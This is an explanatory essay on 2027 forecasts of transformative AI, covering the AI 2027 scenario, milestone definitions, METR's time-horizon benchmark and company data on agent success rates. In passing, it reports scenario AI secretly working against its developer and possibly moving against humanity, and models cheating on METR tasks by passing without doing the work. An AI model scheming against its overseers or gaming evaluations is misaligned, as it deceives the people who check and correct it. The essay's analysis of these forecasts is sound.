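# Forecasts of transformative AI around 2027 and how much confidence they deserve

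## What is forecast for 2027, and what a forecast date means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Because the term is defined by impact, no test score can settle whether a system qualifies. People have guessed at its arrival date for decades, and since the spring of 2025 they have named 2027 most often. Forecasts for that year mostly assume that AI companies will first automate the programming that goes into AI research, then the research as a whole, and that the automated research will produce far more capable AI within months. Forecasters call this last stage an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes progress faster and faster without further growth in human effort.

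Much of the attention to 2027 comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and left in 2024 to found the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting tournament run by the American policy institute RAND. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the group's material as a story.

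### The scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead. Early in 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%, meaning OpenBrain does a week and a half's worth of research in one week. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which the authors equate with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress still only quadruples, because experiments need computing power and each extra unit of coding labour adds less than the last.

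By June the multiplier is ten. In September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo in October, and the story then splits into an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which the race continues and superintelligence arrives in December. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) roughly estimated that most of the economy would be automated by about 2029 and that, if the AI's goals are wrong, it might move against humanity as early as 2030.

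AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped the first version and did it again. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, it relies on a timelines model and on estimates of how much AI would speed up its own development, and the authors warn that this part is far less grounded.

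The scenario reached people well beyond the usual readership of AI forecasts. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of a Guardian article, reports that US Vice President JD Vance appeared to allude to it in an interview that May and that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed it as a work of fiction.

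### The milestones, in order

A forecaster can expect a superhuman coder in March without expecting an automated economy two years later. The table lists the steps in the order the AI Futures Project expects them. The dates come from the race ending, except for the last, which is Alexander's.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
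| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | none (a later definition) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI leads the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one | November 2027 |
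| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can automate all white-collar work | none (a later definition) |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2027 |
| Transformative effect | The world changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | most of the economy automated by about 2029 |

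The doubled gaps for SIAR and ASI come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025. The earlier scenario used only the phrases "vastly better" and "much better". The group also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a somewhat weaker test, because AI can be worth more to a company than its engineers without beating the best of them at everything.

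The step from Automated Coder (AC) to SAR is the important one for an intelligence explosion. An AC makes experiments quicker to build, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. This skill is called research taste, and the need for it is why OpenBrain keeps its human researchers for months after Agent-3 has taken over the coding. TED-AI is a further step because it covers every desk job, not only those inside an AI company. Even TED-AI describes only what AI can do, and the economy may take much longer to adapt to it.

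Two people who both say "2027" may mean milestones that could be years apart, such as the Automated Coder and superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland put 30% on superintelligence following the Automated Coder within one year and 60% on its following within three. On those numbers, if the Automated Coder arrived in mid-2027, there would be a 40% chance that superintelligence had still not arrived by mid-2030. *AI 2027* allows for a similar spread. In its story, AI takes the twelve months of 2027 to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks, but it treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years.

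A single prediction can also be unclear about what it forecasts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separately predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which it describes, in effect, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says it is not entirely clear whether that description refers to the beginning of a range of capability or to its middle or upper part. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an older and looser term for AI that can match people at most cognitive work. *AI 2027* borrows the "country of geniuses" phrase to describe OpenBrain's position in June, after the superhuman coder and before the Superhuman AI Researcher.

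Some timelines end at an event rather than a capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several that people have in mind when they talk about how long is left: an effect in the physical world, humans being functionally out of the loop in AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. He also quotes a complaint from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" that some people use losing "control" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. This ambiguity makes a forecast date for losing control hard to compare with other forecasts.

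### One forecast, several dates

Even after settling which event to predict, a careful forecaster has a probability distribution rather than a single date. The distribution is a set of possible dates, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

| Year | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
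| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| Later | 48% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year. Here it is 2027, at 16%, provided that no later year gets more, which still leaves an 84% chance that the event doesn't happen that year. The median is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. The cumulative probability is 44% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. The forecaster can truthfully give either year as the forecast.

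AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. The event cannot happen in the past but could be decades away, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years, with a long tail after that. This puts the mode before the median. Quoting the mode therefore makes a forecast sound more imminent than quoting the median, which explains most of the public misreading of *AI 2027*.

Neither figure shows how unsure the forecaster is, but an interval does. An 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival (the 10th percentile) to the date by which the chance is 90% (the 90th percentile). In the invented example, it starts in spring 2027 if the 16% is spread evenly across the year. Its end depends on how the forecaster spreads the remaining 48%. The interval ends in 2040 at 4% a year and in 2049 at 2% a year, while the mode and median stay the same.

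Real intervals can be wider than that. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. That interval spans more than 57 years, with five of them before the median. Lifland therefore gave full automation of coding about a one in ten chance of arriving by mid-2027, but did not expect it by then.

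### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast applies only if its assumptions hold. In the most prominent recent one, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

Assuming that nobody slows AI down can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance in 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to delay it past 2027. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the same forecaster can call the event likely if nobody intervenes and less likely than not overall. Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he attached no condition to that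 figure. Some of the gap between their forecasts may come from this difference in conditions.

In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to pause or slow down, which would make their own assumption false. If companies did slow down and 2027 passed without transformative AI, we would learn very little about whether the forecast had been any good.

The scenario's estimates for later milestones assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore the chance of each step, given the steps before it, multiplied together. If we use the invented 16% for a coder in 2027, and invent a 50% chance that superintelligence then follows before the end of the year, the chance that both happen in 2027 is 8%. Each added detail, such as a theft in February or a leak in October, lowers it further. A scenario is therefore much less probable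 than the general direction it illustrates, and readers who treat it as a schedule have more confidence in it than its authors did.

### The dispute over the title

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI (by which he means roughly TED-AI). Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. Alexander said on launch day that the others' medians lay later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

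*AI 2027* centers on that year mainly because it was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the group started the first draft in January 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives his median as 2027 from December 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, two months before publication. Alexander explained that the group kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year (his mode) and changing them would have been annoying.

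Some readers on forecasting forums objected that the title was misleading. They said it led the public to associate the project with a year that none of its authors held as a median, and that it could damage their credibility if 2027 turned out to be ordinary. One author has since written that a title without a year, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better.

Using the most likely year in the title is defensible, because a story needs specific dates, and AI 2027 repeatedly states that its authors were unsure. But people may see the title without reading the text, and when a forecast is skewed toward later years, the mode makes the event sound nearer than the median or mean would. On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". It explains that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at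 publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Misreporting continued despite the note. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror that had, in its view, misreported a new version of its model. Some implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. Several compared the old mode with an output of the new model run with median settings, and presented the difference as a delay. By that method, the forecaster in the invented table above would appear to slip from 2027 to 2030 without having changed any numbers. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Antena 3's article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team expected later dates, but its headline announced that the end was coming later.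 The group had in fact lengthened its forecasts by then, though by less than a comparison of a mode with a median would suggest.

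## The trend in the length of tasks AI can do, and how far it carries over to real work

Forecasts for 2027 rely more on the time horizon than on any other measurement. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes that line to attack it in *Against the METR graph*, and thinks we can learn almost nothing from the test about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

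Measuring tasks by how long they take humans is appealing because it puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Models tend to reach the top of an ordinary benchmark soon after it comes out, and scores on the old test can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained that human working time makes it possible to compare GPT-2, which could barely finish a coherent paragraph, with a model that writes complex programs.

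### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that have a clear goal and can be scored automatically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) combines three collections of these tasks. The first consists of 66 small pieces of software work that each take a person between one and thirty seconds. The second, HCAST, is a broader set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The third, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours.

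METR then pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. People start each task without knowing the project, so two hours on METR's scale means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would usually be quicker.

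Next, the model attempts each task six times, inside software that lets it run commands and see the results. Staff look through suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as

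p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p reaches 0.8, and rearranging the formula puts it at h divided by 4^(1/b).

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much that division can matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon on METR's first task suite as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which makes b about 0.58. On the same curve, its 90% horizon would be roughly seven minutes and its 95% horizon about two. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require a large number of very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result.

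The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

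### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on it. The first five rows of the table come from that release (METR, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | not included |
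| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | not included |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | not included |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | included |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | about 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range | included |

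The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's site in April. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview and includes METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

The correction in the last column fixed a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. METR (2026) found that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The horizon could therefore be as low as 256 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 171 minutes for GPT-5.

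### Three doubling times

On a logarithmic scale, the models fall close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR's January release supports three estimates of that interval, depending on which models the fit includes.

| Doubling time | Models included | Growth in a year | Same period on the old suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | from 2024 on | about 17-fold | 108.9 days |
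| 130.8 days | from 2023 on | about 7-fold | 165.3 days |
| 196.5 days | from 2019 on, with old-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | about 3.6-fold | 195.8 days |

METR calculated all three doubling times before the March correction. A 20% cut to the newest models' estimates is only about a third of a doubling, so spread over two years of data, it would lengthen the shortest doubling time by a few days.

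Changing the task suite made more difference. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 therefore reflects the choice of tasks, and doubling times of "89 days" and "seven months" may describe the same models.

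It's hard to say which figure deserves the most weight. The 89-day trend best describes current progress, but it rests on the least data, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The long trend has the most data, though much of it comes from models that worked quite differently from today's. The choice depends on whether a lasting period of faster progress began in 2024 or companies had a temporary burst of gains.

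### Extending the line to a work-year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or 6.97 doublings. Multiplying 6.97 by each doubling time and counting from March 2026 gives the dates in the third column below. The last column repeats the calculation for 80% success, starting from the four hours that the technology writer Ramez Naam gives for Mythos Preview. It uses the same doubling times because METR finds the two trends very similar.

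| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | about 20 months | late 2027 | May 2028 |
| 130.8 days | about 30 months | September 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 196.5 days | about 45 months | late 2029 | early 2031 |

Of the six combinations, only the one with the fastest of the three trends and a 50% success rate gives a date in 2027. Some forecasters instead get to 2027 with a curve that rises faster than exponentially. METR tried such a curve on the models released up to March 2025, but a plain exponential fitted them much better.

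METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the trend at one to four doublings a year. It concluded that if the trend continued for another two to four years, AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks some time between March 2027 and March 2029.

Progress may have outpaced that forecast. On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in The Information, GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that is right, AI reached week-long tasks on METR's benchmark several months before the forecast window opened. But METR's 2025 forecast was about general-purpose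 agents and a wide range of work, which is much broader than what a benchmark covers.

On the newer figures, AI would reach work-year tasks in May 2028, about six months after the earliest date in the table, which comes from the fastest of the older trends. Going from 40 hours, at Astra's release in September 2026, to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each.

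Linking a horizon of 2,000 hours to a milestone that forecasters name, such as the Automated Coder, requires a further argument. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that readers had taken METR's trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. It argued that METR's study contained little about such AI beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

### How firm the numbers are

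When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing task suite. The extrapolation above therefore starts at the limit of what METR could reliably measure and ends at a task length 125 times greater.

METR's estimates for the best models are imprecise because its suite has too few hard tasks. To place a model's curve, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and the best models now pass almost all of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence to limit the top of its range, and its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely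 noisy, we really mean it." The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so starting from one instead of the other moves the projected date when AI can do tasks that take a person a work-year by eleven months to two years, depending on the trend.

The human times also contain errors. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who failed or gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

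This is expected, because an error that stretches every task by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Such an error also shifts a forecast date less than its size suggests, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the newest models look weaker. This bias could change the slope, and he couldn't test for it.

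Witkin criticizes the human sample more harshly, calling it exceedingly small and saying that METR drew it from its own peers. This matters a lot for judging what a "16-hour" model can do. The reanalysis suggests that it matters less for estimating how fast the length of tasks AI can do is growing.

Models sometimes cheat by getting a passing mark without doing the work, so METR must also decide how to score those runs. It can count them as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and each option produces a different horizon. The choice matters most for long tasks, where there are so few results that reclassifying a handful of runs can move the curve.

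In May 2026 Marcus objected, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI all along. He replied to claims that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by saying that there was plenty of room left on the same tasks if the bar was 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar, but a stricter standard pushes the date back by a fixed number of doublings as long as the trends at the two success rates stay parallel. METR's data support that assumption for 80%, but nobody has the data to test it at 99%.

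### Tasks that a program can mark

All these problems concern how well METR measures what it set out to measure. A larger doubt is whether tasks like METR's resemble the work that forecasters care about.

Kwa and colleagues themselves listed several systematic differences between their tasks and real work, and Witkin builds much of his case on them. A program marks every task, which rules out most work that calls for a value judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise a mistake severely. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

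METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that their success rate dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

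AI's rate of improvement, as well as its level of ability, may differ between METR's tasks and real work. Companies have achieved much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces those that score well. This works best when scoring is easy and automatic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. METR's suite consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may measure AI progress where it is fastest.

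Kinniment and colleagues' November measurements partly tested this by including open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the new tasks, said the result didn't surprise him.

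Designing a useful evaluation is close to the everyday work of a researcher at an AI company. It takes research taste, the skill that separates an Automated Coder from a Superhuman AI Researcher. The trend on checkable tasks is evidence about progress towards an Automated Coder, but much weaker evidence about progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher. There is only one round of scores so far, and it will take at least one more to estimate even a rough trend in whether models are catching up on judgement.

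METR has also tested agents on an open-ended research problem, measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the total budget, including computing power for experiments, at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the human only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend some 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each further 1% gain in speed, and called this figure very uncertain.

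Six models then had up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. Automatic marking doesn't explain the weak results, because a program can time a training run exactly. Volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and METR's human contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

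### What OpenAI's and Google's own work shows

Naam makes the most direct attack on the time-horizon trend, in an argument he first published in September 2026 and extended in November. He argues that there is no need to guess from a benchmark how AI performs on AI research, because two companies have now published how often their agents succeed on the jobs their staff actually give them.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam concludes that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then estimates the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, that such models would have on METR's test. METR has no reliable values at this level, so he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points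 on that index. His estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold, and that the gap has been growing.

His factor of 33 needs some care because it compares an observation with an extrapolation, and METR may well have found a figure lower than the extrapolated one had it been able to measure these models directly. The two sides also use different hours. METR counts the time a capable person new to the project would take, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the code could be as much as ten times faster. He adds that *AI 2027* predicted a gap between benchmark times and real ones. If the full factor of ten applies, a factor of about 3.3 remains unexplained at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google.

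A gap of constant size matters less than it seems, because with exponential growth it only delays a forecast by a fixed time. Naam concedes this, noting that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His full factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 15 months on METR's fastest trend and by 2.7 years on its slowest. The delay would be much longer if real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, as he says they did at OpenAI between June and October. His evidence for slower growth comes only from OpenAI, because Google has published data for a single period.

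OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the following success rates for work that agents did on their own. The lower two rows, which aren't OpenAI's, come from putting its percentages into the logistic formula, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
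| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The calculation supports Naam's low estimate. It gives a similar 80% horizon, though it is cruder and leaves out his adjustments. The 50% horizon of 2¼ hours is also far below the working week that METR's benchmark reportedly shows for GPT-6 Astra.

His claim about slow growth is true only of the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which falls between METR's figures of 131 and 196 days. Rapid growth is also clear without a formula. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at around those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

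Both lines come from the same four percentages. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the fitted curve also became flatter, so its 80% point barely moved. That point is at about 15 minutes, well below the two-hour tasks where the table begins, so small changes in assumptions move it a lot. If one job in ten failed whatever its length, because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke, the same percentages would give an 80% horizon on the remaining jobs that rose from about 15 minutes to about 26. Naam allows for such failures and reports that his conclusions survive. Even with the one-in-ten assumption, the 80% horizon doubles only about every nine months, which is slower than any of METR's trends. So he has a point about reliable work, but the evidence doesn't support his broader statement that improvement is "much, much slower" than forecast.

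OpenAI measured its agents on tasks its researchers chose to give them rather than on a fixed test, and fitting a curve to the results can't correct for that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large because success varies so much with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, the average would rise even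 if the models didn't improve. The average can also understate improvement, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder and vaguer tasks.

The figures also include little of the work that METR's models did badly on. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and assessed the results, and they rarely used agents for high-level planning. Tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in more than half the time at that point, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The November figure of 35% unaided success means that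 more than half of these tasks still need a person to step in.

The company data can be extrapolated in the same way as METR's. At five months per doubling from 2¼ hours in October 2026, OpenAI's agents would have even odds of completing a 2,000-hour task, or one work-year, around the end of 2030. If those hours are hours of work by OpenAI's own staff, and the staff are ten times faster than METR's contractors, METR's work-year would take them only 200 hours, and the date becomes mid-2029. Two data points seven months apart are a poor basis for a forecast three or four years ahead, and a few more quarters of company data could move either date considerably. For now, the company data put work-year tasks one to three years later than METR's fastest trend does.

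## From a trend to a date: how the AI 2027 authors' models work

Extending METR's trend gives a projected date when AI could complete tasks of a given length, such as a work-year. To get a date for a milestone, a forecaster also has to decide how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers, whether the trend will stay exponential, and how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project has built two models that do this. The first came out with *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the second replaced it that December.

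*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presented the first model, along with separate estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch. The paper forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder. By the paper's definition, the AI company could then use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks include building experiments but not choosing them. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, large catastrophe or serious supply disruption.

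### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The first method extends the time horizon trend from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling it every 4.5 months. METR's data gave a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months by judging how much weight to give the recent speed-up, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

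The two authors gave very different medians for the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work and timed against the best humans. He raised it to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks differ from real work and METR times people who are new to each project.

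The method then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about five weeks because companies have their models before the public does. It also shortens the wait to allow for AI speeding up research. Lifland's median estimate is that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. The speedup rises towards that level as AI improves. It applies only to algorithms, which the authors counted as half of AI progress, with computing power as the other half.

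Nearly every input is uncertain, so the forecast comes from a simulation. A program draws a value for each input from a probability distribution, simulates one day at a time until AI has made enough progress, and records the date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of dates is the forecast.

Lifland trusted the second method, "benchmarks and gaps", more. It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. The authors put that level at a score of 1.5, and the best AI at the time scored about 0.6. They then estimated how long AI would take to get from solving those problems to doing the whole job of an engineer at an AI company. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

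| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
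| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the distributions are lopsided and the median of the total is higher than the total of the medians. But they show where the forecasts differ. FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than the other two did. Its later date comes entirely from the rows below, which cover things METR's test mostly leaves out.

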